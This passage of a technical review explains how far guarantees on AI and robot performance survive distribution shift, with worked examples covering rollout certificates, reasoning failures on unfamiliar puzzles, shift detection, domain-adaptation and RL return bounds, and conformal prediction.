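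The researchers trained models from scratch on letter puzzles so that they could control the training data completely. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. A typical puzzle applies two operations in turn, and the model must write the intermediate string and then the answer. The models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters.

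On familiar combinations, the models solved every puzzle. Zhao and colleagues then changed the task, the length and the format:

- **Task.** A model that had seen every combination except moving the first letter twice got the intermediate string right every time, but the final answer only 0.01% of the time. It had started correctly and then finished as in a combination it knew.
- **Length.** A model trained on four-letter strings solved no puzzles with three or five letters. It often added or dropped letters to get back to four.
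- **Format.** Inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in the question lowered accuracy steadily as the number of changes grew.

The written steps did not indicate whether the answer was right. Because the two operations give the same result in either order, a model trained on one order always answered correctly when tested on the other, but its intermediate string was always wrong. A further round of training fixed the failures quickly when its data included new examples. For a new combination of operations, these examples needed to make up only about 0.015% of that data.

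Zhao and colleagues also offer a bound on the error:

test error ≤ training error + 2B × TV + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

B is the largest possible loss on one puzzle, TV is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the permitted chance that the sample was misleading. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, then B = 1, and the bound is vacuous once the distance reaches 0.5. Going from four letters to five puts the distance at its maximum of 1, because the two sets share no puzzles. The bound is therefore consistent with the models failing in these tests, but it does not predict that they will. Its last term also requires examples that were not used to fit the model, which rules out the training examples.

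Some of the failures are weak evidence of poor reasoning. In the hardest tests, the question contained an unexplained symbol for an operation the model had never seen, so no reasoner could have solved it. The tests with new combinations and lengths are fairer because the model had already seen each operation.

It is also unclear how far the findings apply to the most capable models. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles lack the richness of natural language, and that nobody can measure the shift for commercial models because their training data are undisclosed. They fine-tuned two larger models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the puzzles. Both solved all the familiar ones, but LLaMA3-8B solved only 8.5% of those with a new combination, and Qwen3-14B only 0.01%. Size and earlier training on ordinary text therefore did not prevent the failure. But the narrow fine-tuning may have caused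 it, much as training on BabyAI made an agent worse at shopping. A model that has practised on many kinds of problem, and has not recently spent thousands of training steps on one, might do better.

### Results on unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests frontier models more directly, using interactive games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to be unfamiliar. People can solve all of them. The best frontier model at the benchmark's release in March 2026 scored 0.50%, according to a later rescoring. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions.

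These results are hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' claim if it means that reasoning breaks down after even a moderate departure from the training data. They fit a weaker version of the claim, that success depends on how closely a new problem resembles something in training. Developers have known the style of the games since March and could have trained their models on similar ones. Without the training data, outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from better reasoning and how much from greater familiarity with such games. The two scores also belong to different models, so they show progress on a fixed test but not how either model's performance falls as games become stranger.

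The harness made a large difference too. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own context management, which controls how much of the earlier interaction stays available to the model. Many of the failures under the standard harness therefore came from how the system handled its history. An agent's policy is the model together with its harness, so a guarantee established for one combination may not hold for another.

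### How success falls with task length

Unlike unfamiliarity, task length has a natural scale. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures to estimate the length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the 50% time horizon. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

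Tasks had to become almost 11 times longer for the model's success rate to fall from 80% to 50%. This decline is more gradual than it would be if every minute of work carried the same risk of failure. In that case, a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would have an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The actual 80% horizon is much shorter, so the success rate began to fall earlier and then fell more slowly. One likely reason is that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. The model may fail some short tasks almost every time and complete some long ones reliably, and an average can conceal these differences. An operator with one particular task could therefore find the model much better or worse than its average success rate for tasks of that length.

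Longer tasks are also not necessarily less familiar. A task can take a person all day because it repeats a routine step hundreds of times, while a one-minute puzzle may require an idea found nowhere in the training data. METR's tasks come largely from software work, which is abundant in language models' training data. METR's curve therefore shows how one model's success falls as mostly familiar kinds of work get longer, and it cannot be used to forecast success on a new kind of work of the same length.

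## What can testing before deployment promise?

The simplest way to get a guarantee is to run a policy many times and count its successes. The measured success rate will differ by chance from the rate the policy would reach over unlimited runs. Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, limits how large that difference is likely to be. Using it requires no knowledge of how the policy works, so it applies to both a robot arm and a language-model agent.

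### A certificate from repeated rollouts

Suppose the delivery robot's makers run N rollouts, each with an independent random draw of street, weather and pedestrians. Each rollout gets a score X between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 for a lost one. The true mean score is μ, which nobody knows, and the average in the test is X̄. The danger is that the makers happened to draw easy rollouts, so that X̄ exceeds μ by some margin t or more. Three steps limit the probability of this:

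1. A positive quantity with mean m reaches a level c with probability at most m/c. Apply this to e^(λS), where S is the sum of all the differences X − μ and λ is any positive number. The average is too high by t when S reaches Nt, so the probability is at most the mean of e^(λS) divided by e^(λNt).
2. The rollouts are independent, so the mean of e^(λS) is the product of N separate means, one for each rollout. Hoeffding showed that each is at most e^(λ²/8) when scores lie between 0 and 1.
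3. The probability is therefore at most e^(Nλ²/8 − λNt). This is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals e^(−2Nt²).

Setting e^(−2Nt²) equal to δ, the permitted chance of being wrong, and solving for t gives the certificate:

with probability at least 1 − δ, μ ≥ X̄ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

If the robot delivers 95% of parcels in 1,000 rollouts and δ is 0.05, the margin is 0.039, so its true success rate is at least about 91%. Halving the margin takes four times as many rollouts. For scores that can only be 0 or 1, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the exact probability of each number of successes, is tighter. The table compares the two bounds at 95% confidence.

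| Rollouts | Success in the test | Hoeffding: at least | Clopper–Pearson: at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 82.8% | 89.8% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 91.1% | 93.7% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 93.8% | 94.6% |

Ruling out rare failures takes far more testing. A thousand rollouts without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. To show that it is below one in a million, the makers would need about three million failure-free rollouts.

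The 95% is the test's confidence level, not the share of deliveries that succeed. If many teams ran such tests, at most 5% of their certificates would overstate the true success rate.

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) states that certificates of this kind require independent rollouts and a simulator that exactly reproduces the probabilities the robot will meet in use. When conditions shift, the second requirement is no longer met, and the certificate guarantees performance only in the simulator.

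Vincent and colleagues also show that choosing the best of several tested policies requires a correction. If a team tests 20 policies at 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong can be as high as 64%, and the policy with the best score is especially likely to have been lucky. Dividing δ, the allowed error probability, by 20 restores the overall 95% confidence. If a policy succeeds in 95% of 1,000 rollouts, the team can then guarantee a success rate of only 89.5% at that confidence.

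### A certified policy in noisy conditions

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to certified policies when conditions change. In one simulation, a robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards, and a rollout fails if the robot misses the goal or exceeds a safety limit. The most reliable of four policies failed in 2.9% of 10,000 rollouts. Its certified maximum failure rate was 3.3%, below the 5% that the researchers allowed.

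They then added random noise scaled to a tenth of the range of each sensor reading and command, and the same policy failed in 68% of rollouts. Noise on the commands alone left its failure rate at 3.0%. The first certificate was correct, but no one could have predicted either result from it. Each noise setting needed its own 10,000 rollouts, and strictly, the certificates cover only the settings tested, not the values between them.

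The same study shows that a bound can be correct but too loose to be useful. One policy had an average reward of 26, but Hoeffding's inequality guaranteed only that its true mean was above −274. The margin grows in proportion to the range of possible rewards, and these figures imply an assumed range of about 20,000. A success rate avoids this problem because it always lies between 0 and 1.

### New tasks from the same source

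A robot can have a good average success rate across a city and still fail nearly always on one street. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, bound the probability that a policy will perform well enough on a task it has not encountered before. A "task" here is a whole environment, with its own dynamics, rewards and starting conditions.

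In their simplest example, an agent must take five steps along a track, and at each step it slips off with probability p. Each value of p is a separate task. The agent succeeds with probability (1 − p)⁵, which is 90% when p is 0.02 and 59% when p is 0.10. A tester doesn't know the p of a given track or how often each p occurs, and has to allow for both.

The tester first draws n tasks at random and runs the policy many times on each. A bound like those above then gives a minimum mean performance for every task, which is wrong with probability at most β. Next, the tester chooses a required performance B and counts the tasks whose minimum falls short of it. Call this number k. The result is a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy reaches B on at least a share 1 − ε of all tasks, where ε solves

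P[Bin(n − k, 1 − β) ≥ K] − (1 − δ/(n + 1)) = P[Bin(n, ε) ≤ n − K]

Bin(n, q) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability q. K is the number of per-task bounds that must be correct, and the tester may try every value of K up to n − k and keep the one that gives the smallest ε. The left side is the permitted error that remains after allowing for wrong bounds on individual tasks. The right side is the chance of drawing so few bad tasks if a share ε of all tasks were bad.

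Suppose the tester draws 200 tasks and the policy's minimum reaches B on all of them. With β = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, the formula guarantees that the policy reaches B on about 93% of new tasks. The figure would be almost 98% if the tester knew the policy's exact performance on each of the 200 tasks instead of having to estimate it from rollouts.

Schnitzer and colleagues checked their certificates on simulated walking and running robots of varying mass and size, and on navigation tasks. They computed the certificates from samples ranging from 50 tasks with 100 rollouts each to 200 tasks with 1,000 each. The certified safety levels never exceeded those measured in 10 million rollouts per environment, and were often close to them. Even the smallest sample takes 5,000 rollouts, which are easy to run in simulation but slow on a real robot.

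The guarantee covers average performance within a new task, so a policy that meets it can still fail on its first attempt. It also applies only to new tasks from the same source as the sampled ones. If the delivery robot's makers draw 200 streets at random from the city map and test the robot on them in summer, the guarantee covers another street from that map in summer, but not the original 200 streets in October. The source usually changes between simulation and reality, and Schnitzer and colleagues leave that step to future work.

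### Using the training data as the test

Scores on training data are normally no basis for a certificate, because training selects whatever does well on those particular examples. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found a way to use them for language models. In this kind of training, a program checks each answer, for example by running the code that the model wrote. Their bound is

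true accuracy ≥ accuracy on training problems − (1 + 1/√n) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

where m is the number of training problems, n is the number of answers sampled per problem, and C is the number of bits needed to describe how training changed the model. A change that fits in C bits is one of at most 2^C possible changes. The bound holds for all of them at once, so it remains valid even though training picked a successful one.

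C is hard to keep small. Zhu and colleagues first trained a version of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, in the usual way. They then trained a second version to imitate it while adjusting only 3,984 numbers, and rounded each of these to one of five values. For mathematics, the whole change could be stored in 7,726 bits. With 456,285 training problems and 64 answers to each, the penalty in the formula is about 0.09. The ordinary versions needed on average almost 15,000 times as many bits, which would raise the penalty to about 10 and make the bound vacuous.

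Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the original model's and 6 to 11 points below the compressed model's. The proof assumes that the original model is independent of the training problems, which is hard to check. If the original model's own training data included some of those problems from the web, it could score well by reproducing memorized answers.

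The bound covers new problems from the same distribution as the training problems. Zhu and colleagues extend it to a different distribution, but their extension starts from the model's accuracy on a scored sample from that distribution. It no longer uses the training accuracy or C, which leaves essentially Hoeffding's certificate. The extension is therefore a new test, and it can't predict the result before someone has collected and scored the new problems.

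On general-knowledge questions, the model trained on mathematics had a guaranteed accuracy 25.9 points above the original model's accuracy. On mathematics, the model trained on database queries had a guaranteed accuracy 4 points below the original model's accuracy. The new test is necessary because nothing in either model's original certificate distinguished these outcomes.

### Why equal scores can hide different policies

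Several rules often fit the training data equally well. In dry weather, the delivery robot could stay on the pavement by following the edge of the kerb or by preferring light grey surfaces to dark ones. Tests in dry weather would lead to the same certificate for both rules, but only the kerb rule would still work when rain darkens the pavement.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues described this problem, called underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained sets of models that differed only in the random numbers used to start or order the training. Image classifiers with almost identical scores on ordinary test pictures differed much more on pixelated ones. Models that detect eye disease in photographs also varied more when the pictures came from a type of camera absent from the training data. A larger ordinary test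 would not have revealed these differences, because the models were equally good at what it measured.

The LIBERO-MOR models that scored equally on standard tests but performed differently under disturbances fit this pattern. However, they are less direct evidence than D'Amour and colleagues' models because they differed in design, not only by chance.

Other research gave more reason to trust ordinary test scores. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many image models before and after shifts such as newly collected photographs, satellite images from later years, and wildlife cameras in new places. On a suitably stretched scale, accuracy after the shift often rose almost in a straight line with accuracy before it. Models mostly lost accuracy under the shift, but those that had been more accurate before it usually still outperformed the others.

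The relation between scores before and after a shift has exceptions. Miller and colleagues themselves found it weak for some artificial image corruptions and for tissue slides from a new hospital. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Lin and colleagues found real datasets on which models with higher ordinary scores did worse after the shift. They argue that earlier studies could miss such cases because they compared too narrow a selection of models. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can also reverse the relation.

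Even where the line holds, finding it requires testing other models on labelled data from the new conditions. The line also describes classifiers that judge one picture at a time, rather than policies. A higher score under ordinary conditions is therefore reasonable evidence for choosing one policy over another before a shift when nothing better is available, but it guarantees nothing about how much performance will drop.

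### Estimating the drop from edited images

Testing a robot in every new condition is slow, so Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tried to predict the results from edited images. An image generator edited images from the robot's cameras at the start of ordinary rollouts, for instance to add a person beside the table or turn the light blue. A second model chose the best of four edits or rejected them all. This produced 100 edited observations for each of 12 conditions.

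The method next measures how much each edited image differs from the policy's training images. A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers before it computes an action, and the method compares this list with the most similar lists from training images. If the distance between them exceeds a threshold, the method flags the image as an anomaly. Majumdar and colleagues set the threshold so that the method flagged about 35% of ordinary images, matching the policy's failure rate in ordinary conditions. The predicted success rate in a new condition is the share of edited images that the method does not flag.

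The predictions were compared with more than 500 grasping trials on a real robot arm, using two policies and at least 20 trials per condition. Predicted and measured success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The method also ranked the conditions fairly well from most to least harmful, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. It correctly predicted that changing the table's height would reduce success far more than having a person stand nearby. In the real trials, the new height cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference.

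Part of the error comes from the small number of trials. With 20 per condition, chance alone produces an average error of up to about 0.09, so the first policy's predictions were about as accurate as the trials could show. The second policy's error was 0.19, about twice that size. That is large for anyone deciding whether to deploy a robot, since the actual success rate could easily be 40% when the prediction is 60%.

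The method is more convincing as a way of choosing what to test or train on next. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance and trained the first policy further. Its success rate in those conditions rose by a factor of two to seven. The policy also improved under other light and table colours for which they had collected no new demonstrations.

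No theorem connects an unusual image with a failed grasp. A policy may handle a strange-looking scene well, or fail in one that looks normal. Replacing the objects with heavier ones of the same appearance would change neither the images nor the prediction. The method also examines only the first moment of each rollout, so it misses problems that arise once the arm is moving.

### Treating a broken bound as evidence of a shift

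A certificate from the old conditions can still be useful after deployment, because if the robot does much worse than the certified bound, the conditions have probably changed. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) built a detector on this idea in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*. They trained policies together with an upper bound on average cost, where cost is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how badly a rollout went, and then compared the bound with the costs in new environments.

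The delivery robot has a certified success rate of 91.1%, so its failure rate should be at most 8.9%. In October it fails on 8 of its first 20 deliveries. If its true failure rate were still within the bound, the probability of 8 or more failures would be at most e^(−2 × 20 × (0.40 − 0.089)²), or about 2%, by Hoeffding's inequality. The operator can reasonably conclude that something relevant has changed, although there is also a 5% chance that the original certificate was wrong.

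Farid and colleagues' detector is designed to respond only to shifts that raise the policy's average cost above its level in training. If the city repaints its benches and the robot delivers as well as before, the detector should raise no alarm, whereas one that compares images might. It can also indicate that the cost has not risen or that the evidence is insufficient, and it limits the probability of wrongly reporting either a rise or no rise. Farid and colleagues tested it on an arm that grasped unfamiliar objects and a drone that flew through wind and denser obstacles, and report that it could detect harmful shifts within a handful of trials.

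An operator can detect a drop in performance quickly only when the drop is large. If the delivery robot began to fail on 30% of deliveries, the operator would need about 34 deliveries to reach 95% confidence by the same calculation. If it failed on 15%, the operator would need about 400. Checking after every delivery would also require a stricter threshold, because each check is another chance of a false alarm.

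The detector has no evidence until the robot fails in the new conditions. That is acceptable if finding out that the weather matters means eight late parcels, but not if it means eight collisions. When a single failure can do serious harm, the warning has to be based on something the robot can observe before it fails.

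## How much can performance fall when the shift is bounded?

A certificate earned in summer need not become worthless in October. If conditions have shifted only a limited distance, the average score can have fallen only by a limited amount. For any score that sums up a decision or a whole rollout in one number,

change in the average score ≤ range of the score × total variation distance

The range is the best possible score minus the worst. A distance of 0.35 means that 35% of the probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. At worst, all of that 35% moves from situations where the policy gets the best score to situations where it gets the worst.

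The delivery robot had a certified success rate of 91.1%. Suppose every delivery is either wholly dry or wholly wet, and the share of wet ones rises from 5% in the tests to 40% in October. The distance is 0.35, so the success rate in October is at least 56.1%. This bound is close to the worst case. A robot that delivers 95.9% of parcels in the dry and none in the wet would average 91.1% in the tests and 57.5% in October. To guarantee a higher rate, the makers would need to know how the robot performs in the wet. If it delivers 80% of parcels there, the same test average implies 87% in October.

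The calculation assumes that only the mix of dry and wet deliveries changes. A wet delivery in October must be as hard as a wet delivery in the tests, and the right way to handle it must be the same.

### When the right answers change too

Domain adaptation, a branch of machine learning, studies rules that learn from one distribution and must then work on another, for which few or no correct answers are available. According to Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, Ben-David and colleagues were the first to analyse the problem rigorously. Their best-known bound applies to rules that give yes-or-no answers:

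error on new data ≤ error on old data + D + λ

The probability that two rules of the kind under consideration, such as two linear rules, disagree can differ between the old and new data. D is the largest such difference over all pairs of rules. λ is the smallest sum of error on the old data and error on the new data that any single rule of that kind can achieve.

The proof compares the learned rule with the rule that achieves λ, here called the ideal rule:

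1. On new data, the learned rule can be wrong only where the ideal rule is wrong or where the two disagree.
2. The two disagree on new data at most D more often than on old data.
3. On old data, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Adding these up gives the learned rule's old error, D, and the ideal rule's errors on both distributions, which together make λ.

Ordinary testing measures the error on old data. Training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones gives an estimate of D, the size of the shift, without requiring any correct answers. If the best classifier mislabels a fraction a of the old inputs and a fraction b of the new ones, the estimate is 1 − (a + b). It is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing and 1 when it makes no mistakes.

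The estimate improves with more images, but slowly for flexible rules. Redko and colleagues give a margin of error that depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules can sort into two groups in every possible way. Linear rules with 999 inputs have a VC dimension of 1,000, and even with a million images from each season, the margin on D is about 0.34 at 95% confidence.

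λ is the term that nobody can measure without new labels. Suppose the delivery robot judges whether each patch of pavement is safe, and half the patches look dark. In summer the dark patches are shade, but in October they are wet leaves that look the same to the camera. The images have not changed, so D is 0. A rule that calls every patch safe makes no errors in summer and is wrong about half the patches in October. Any single rule must misjudge the dark patches in one season or the other, so λ is 0.5 and the bound is exactly right. But the October images give no hint of this, and while λ is unknown, no number of them can guarantee a low error. Most of the bounds that Redko and colleagues compare contain a term with this problem.

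### From one decision to many

Because a policy's actions affect what it meets next, a small shift in each transition can add up over a rollout. Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, prove a limit on the total effect. Suppose that for every state and action, the probabilities of the next state differ by at most e in total variation between training and use. The policy, the rewards and the starting conditions stay the same. Then

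change in return ≤ 2γ × Rmax × e / (1 − γ)²

where Rmax is the largest size of a single reward and γ is the discount factor. Each part of the formula has a meaning:

- **e** limits the probability that a given step turns out differently because of the shift.
- **Rmax / (1 − γ)** is the largest possible return, and so the most that one different step can cost when rewards are never negative.
- **The other 1 / (1 − γ)** counts the steps at which this can happen, with later steps counting for less. For γ = 0.99 it is 100.
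- **γ** appears on top because a transition affects only the rewards that come after it.
- **The 2** allows for rewards as low as −Rmax, which double the range.

With γ = 0.99 and rewards from 0 to 1, the largest possible return is 100. A shift of e = 0.001 allows a loss of 19.8, and beyond about e = 0.005 the bound is vacuous because it exceeds 100. The factor of 2 in the bound is unnecessary here because the rewards are never negative. Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues prove a version without it in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their version allows a loss of 9.9 for the same shift and becomes vacuous at about e = 0.01.

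A simple example shows that losses near the bound can occur. Suppose the robot earns 1 at every step in training, for a return of 100. After the shift, at each step there is a probability e that its wheel gets stuck in a drain, after which it earns nothing. The return V satisfies V = 1 + γ(1 − e)V, so V = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − e)). For e = 0.001, this is about 91.

| Shift per step, e | Loss allowed, with the 2 | Loss allowed, without the 2 | Actual loss from the trap |
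|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 19.8 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.005 | 99 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.01 | vacuous | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.02 | vacuous | vacuous | 66.4 |

No shift of size e can cause a larger loss than the trap does. At each step, the old and new environments can be matched so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − e. The largest loss L therefore satisfies L ≤ γ[(1 − e)L + 100e], and solving for L gives exactly the trap's figures. This sharper limit never becomes vacuous, but a policy can still lose two thirds of its return when one step in fifty goes differently.

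Longer horizons weaken the guarantee further. If the delivery robot makes ten decisions a second, a discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of only about ten seconds. To cover a journey of about 17 minutes, or 10,000 decisions, γ would have to be about 0.9999, and even the version of the bound without the 2 would be vacuous for any e above 0.0001.

The definition of e is also demanding because it covers every state and action. If black ice forms at a single crossing, the next-state probabilities there may change completely, which would put e close to 1 for the whole city. Hossain and colleagues' proof also works with a less strict measure, the average shift over the states and actions that the policy encountered before the change. If the crossing accounts for one step in a thousand, that average is at most 0.001. The robot's makers could use their old records to estimate how often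 it visits the crossing, but they would still need to know where the ice is.

### When the policy's own behaviour changes

The return bound assumes that the policy acts the same way in the same state. This assumption can fail when a knock tilts the robot's camera, because the robot sees a different image of the same pavement and may choose a different action.

Hossain and colleagues prove a related bound for changes in behaviour. They steer a policy that its owner cannot retrain, blending its actions with those of a second policy. Their bound on the return includes a penalty of 2γ / (1 − γ)², which is 19,800 for γ = 0.99, multiplied by two factors: the largest distance between the blended and original policies' action probabilities in any state, and the size of the immediate advantage or disadvantage from the new actions.

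Hossain and colleagues estimated the penalty for simulated walking, running and hopping robots. The largest distance was close to 1 for every blend, so the penalty was about 19,000 even with the last factor set to 1. In their main rollouts, the best blend gained 55 to 144 points where steering helped and lost 291 to 2,030 where it hurt. In a harder set of tests, steering cut one walking robot's return from 4,920 to below 400. They therefore use the bound only to describe a trade-off, not to predict returns.

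Part of the gap comes from taking the largest distance over all states. On one robot, a blend that gave the original policy 90% of the weight differed from it by at most about 0.13 on average. But multiplying even 0.13 by 19,800 gives more than 2,500.

### Distance to the nearest training task

Another approach avoids comparing every transition and asks how far a new task is from the closest one in training. Hidaoui and colleagues trained teams of simulated agents on recordings of earlier rollouts. In one environment, robots fetch shelves in a warehouse, and each task has its own layout and number of robots. For a new task, they prove that

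regret ≤ ε + 2L × distance to the nearest training task

Regret here is how far a policy's return falls below that of the best policy for the task. ε is the trained policy's largest regret on any training task, and L is the most any policy's return can change per unit of distance between tasks.

The factor of 2 appears because the distance between the new task and the nearest training task enters the bound twice. The best policy for the new task would lose at most L times that distance if it were used on the training task. On the training task, the trained policy is at most ε worse than the best policy. The trained policy then loses at most L times the distance when it is used on the new task.

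Like the return bound, this formula depends on the squared horizon, with one factor of the horizon in L and the other in the distance. Hidaoui and colleagues suggest a distance that adds the difference in rewards to γ × Rmax / (1 − γ) times the total variation distance between next-state distributions. Their proof then gives L = 1 / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and rewards from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.001 in the transitions gives a distance of 0.099 and L is 100, so the second term is 19.8. This is twice the sharper return bound of 9.9, because that bound is applied once in each direction.

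A different distance, such as the number of shelves that have moved, may make L enormous. Moving one shelf might block the only aisle to half the warehouse and ruin the return of a policy that worked before. Hidaoui and colleagues acknowledge that a useful L may not exist for tasks whose structure changes abruptly.

They also say that the distance in the theorem cannot be computed directly. Instead, they describe each task by two numbers, such as how many shelves and robots it has, and use those numbers to measure how far a new task is from the nearest training task. This distance shrank as the training set grew, which was almost inevitable because adding a task can never move the nearest one further away. Two warehouses with the same numbers of shelves and robots also count as identical, even if their layouts differ.

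The experiments support varied training more strongly than they support the exact bound. When Hidaoui and colleagues increased the number of training tasks from one to between five and ten, average performance on unseen tasks rose by a factor of 5.4 in the warehouse and 1.3 in a foraging game. The change also lowered performance on the training tasks in the warehouse, as we would expect if ε grew while the distance shrank. Adding more recordings of the same warehouse tasks improved performance on those tasks but hardly helped on new ones. The delivery robot would likewise gain more from training on a few rainy streets than from another thousand hours of training in sunshine.

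A larger model can reduce only ε in the bound. It may fit the training tasks better, but the second term stays the same because model size does not change the distance between summer and October, and L already has to hold for every policy. Performance on unseen warehouse tasks did improve as models grew from 116,000 to 6.2 million parameters. This is consistent with a smaller ε, but the experiment does not rule out that the larger models also learned something more general, which the bound has no term for.

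### Prediction sets that hold with a chosen probability

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a range or set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Suppose the delivery company's software predicts how long each delivery will take. The operator takes 99 deliveries not used to fit the software and records how many minutes each prediction was off. For a 90% guarantee, the operator finds the 90th smallest error, say six minutes, and gives every later prediction a margin of plus or minus six minutes. In general, with n errors and a target probability of 1 − α, the operator uses the error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

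If the next delivery comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. This requires the deliveries to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The guarantee holds even if the software predicts poorly, but the range is then wider. The 90%, known as the coverage, is an average over deliveries, so the range could be right 98% of the time on short routes and much less often on long ones. The same method can set a threshold for other scores, such as one that decides when a policy should hand over control.

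When conditions change, the next delivery no longer has an equal chance of every rank. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, limit the damage:

loss of coverage ≤ (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The operator must assign each past delivery i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 without looking at the data. The quantity dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole sequence of deliveries and the same sequence with delivery i and the new one swapped. If deliveries are independent, dᵢ is at most 2t − t², where t is the total variation distance between the distributions of those two deliveries. Ordinary conformal prediction gives every delivery a weight of 1.

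Giving older data less weight helps when conditions drift. Suppose the robot makes one delivery a day, and a delivery from k days ago is at a distance of 0.005k from today's. With equal weights, coverage may fall by 41 points, so the 90% range is guaranteed to be right only 49% of the time. If each delivery's weight shrinks by 5% per day of age, coverage may fall by 17 points, which leaves a guarantee of 73%. Shrinking the weights faster would reduce the loss further but make less use of the older data. At 10% a day, the 99 deliveries would no longer have enough total weight to give a finite 90% range.

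Barber and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on records of electricity use in Australia. Its coverage stayed close to the 90% target, while that of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below it over a long stretch of the data.

### Why the distance is hard to estimate

All these bounds depend on the size of the shift, but the total variation distance is usually impossible to estimate from data. Two samples of camera images will almost never have an image in common, even if they come from the same street on the same day, so judging by the samples alone, the distributions look as far apart as possible. Redko and colleagues note that no finite sample is enough to estimate the distance for arbitrary distributions. The problem is worse in conformal prediction, because the operator may not yet have seen any outcomes from the new conditions. The size of the shift is therefore usually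 assumed, and a developer who is willing to assume it can also train a policy against every shift of that size.

The Wasserstein distance, from optimal transport, takes the severity of a shift into account. It is the smallest average amount by which probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If a camera had a fixed angle in training, turning it by 1 degree gives a Wasserstein distance of 1 degree and turning it by 15 degrees gives 15, whereas total variation is 1 for both. If the success rate falls by at most K points per degree, the total loss is at most K times the Wasserstein distance.

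The difficulty now is finding K. In the LIBERO-MOR tests, camera shifts of up to 5 degrees lowered GR00T-N1.7's success rate by 32 points. If the angle caused all of that loss, K is at least 6.4 points per degree. For a 15-degree shift, the bound then allows a loss of at least 96 points, which is more than the model's entire 95% success rate without the shift. The measured loss was 66 points. K has to match the steepest part of the degradation curve, so the bound is loose wherever the curve is flatter.

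Using a different distance also leaves the other problems unsolved. The Wasserstein bounds in Redko and colleagues' survey still contain a term that cannot be estimated. Hossain and colleagues outline a Wasserstein version of their bound on changed behaviour, which still has the factor of 2γ / (1 − γ)².

Barber and colleagues prove that their bound for conformal prediction also holds if we measure the distance between the lists of prediction errors instead of the distance between the data. The distance between the errors is never larger and is often much smaller. Repainting the benches, for instance, changes the images but need not change the errors in predicted delivery times.

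*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) goes further by replacing total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of falling at or below any one threshold, such as an error of six minutes or less. Total variation is the largest difference over all events, including those irrelevant to the threshold. If the past errors share one distribution and all the errors are independent and continuous, coverage falls by at most the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the distributions of the old and new errors.

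One of Paul and Kuchibhotla's examples shows how much the limit on lost coverage can depend on the distance used. In it, m past errors have fixed values spaced evenly between 0 and 1, and the new error is equally likely to fall anywhere in that interval. The total variation distance between each past error and the new one is 1, so the limit approaches 2 as m grows, which guarantees nothing. With the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance and a slightly wider range of answers, the limit is 3/(2m), or 1.5 percentage points for 100 past errors. Taken together, the past errors are spread almost exactly like the new error's distribution, so the threshold they set is nearly right.

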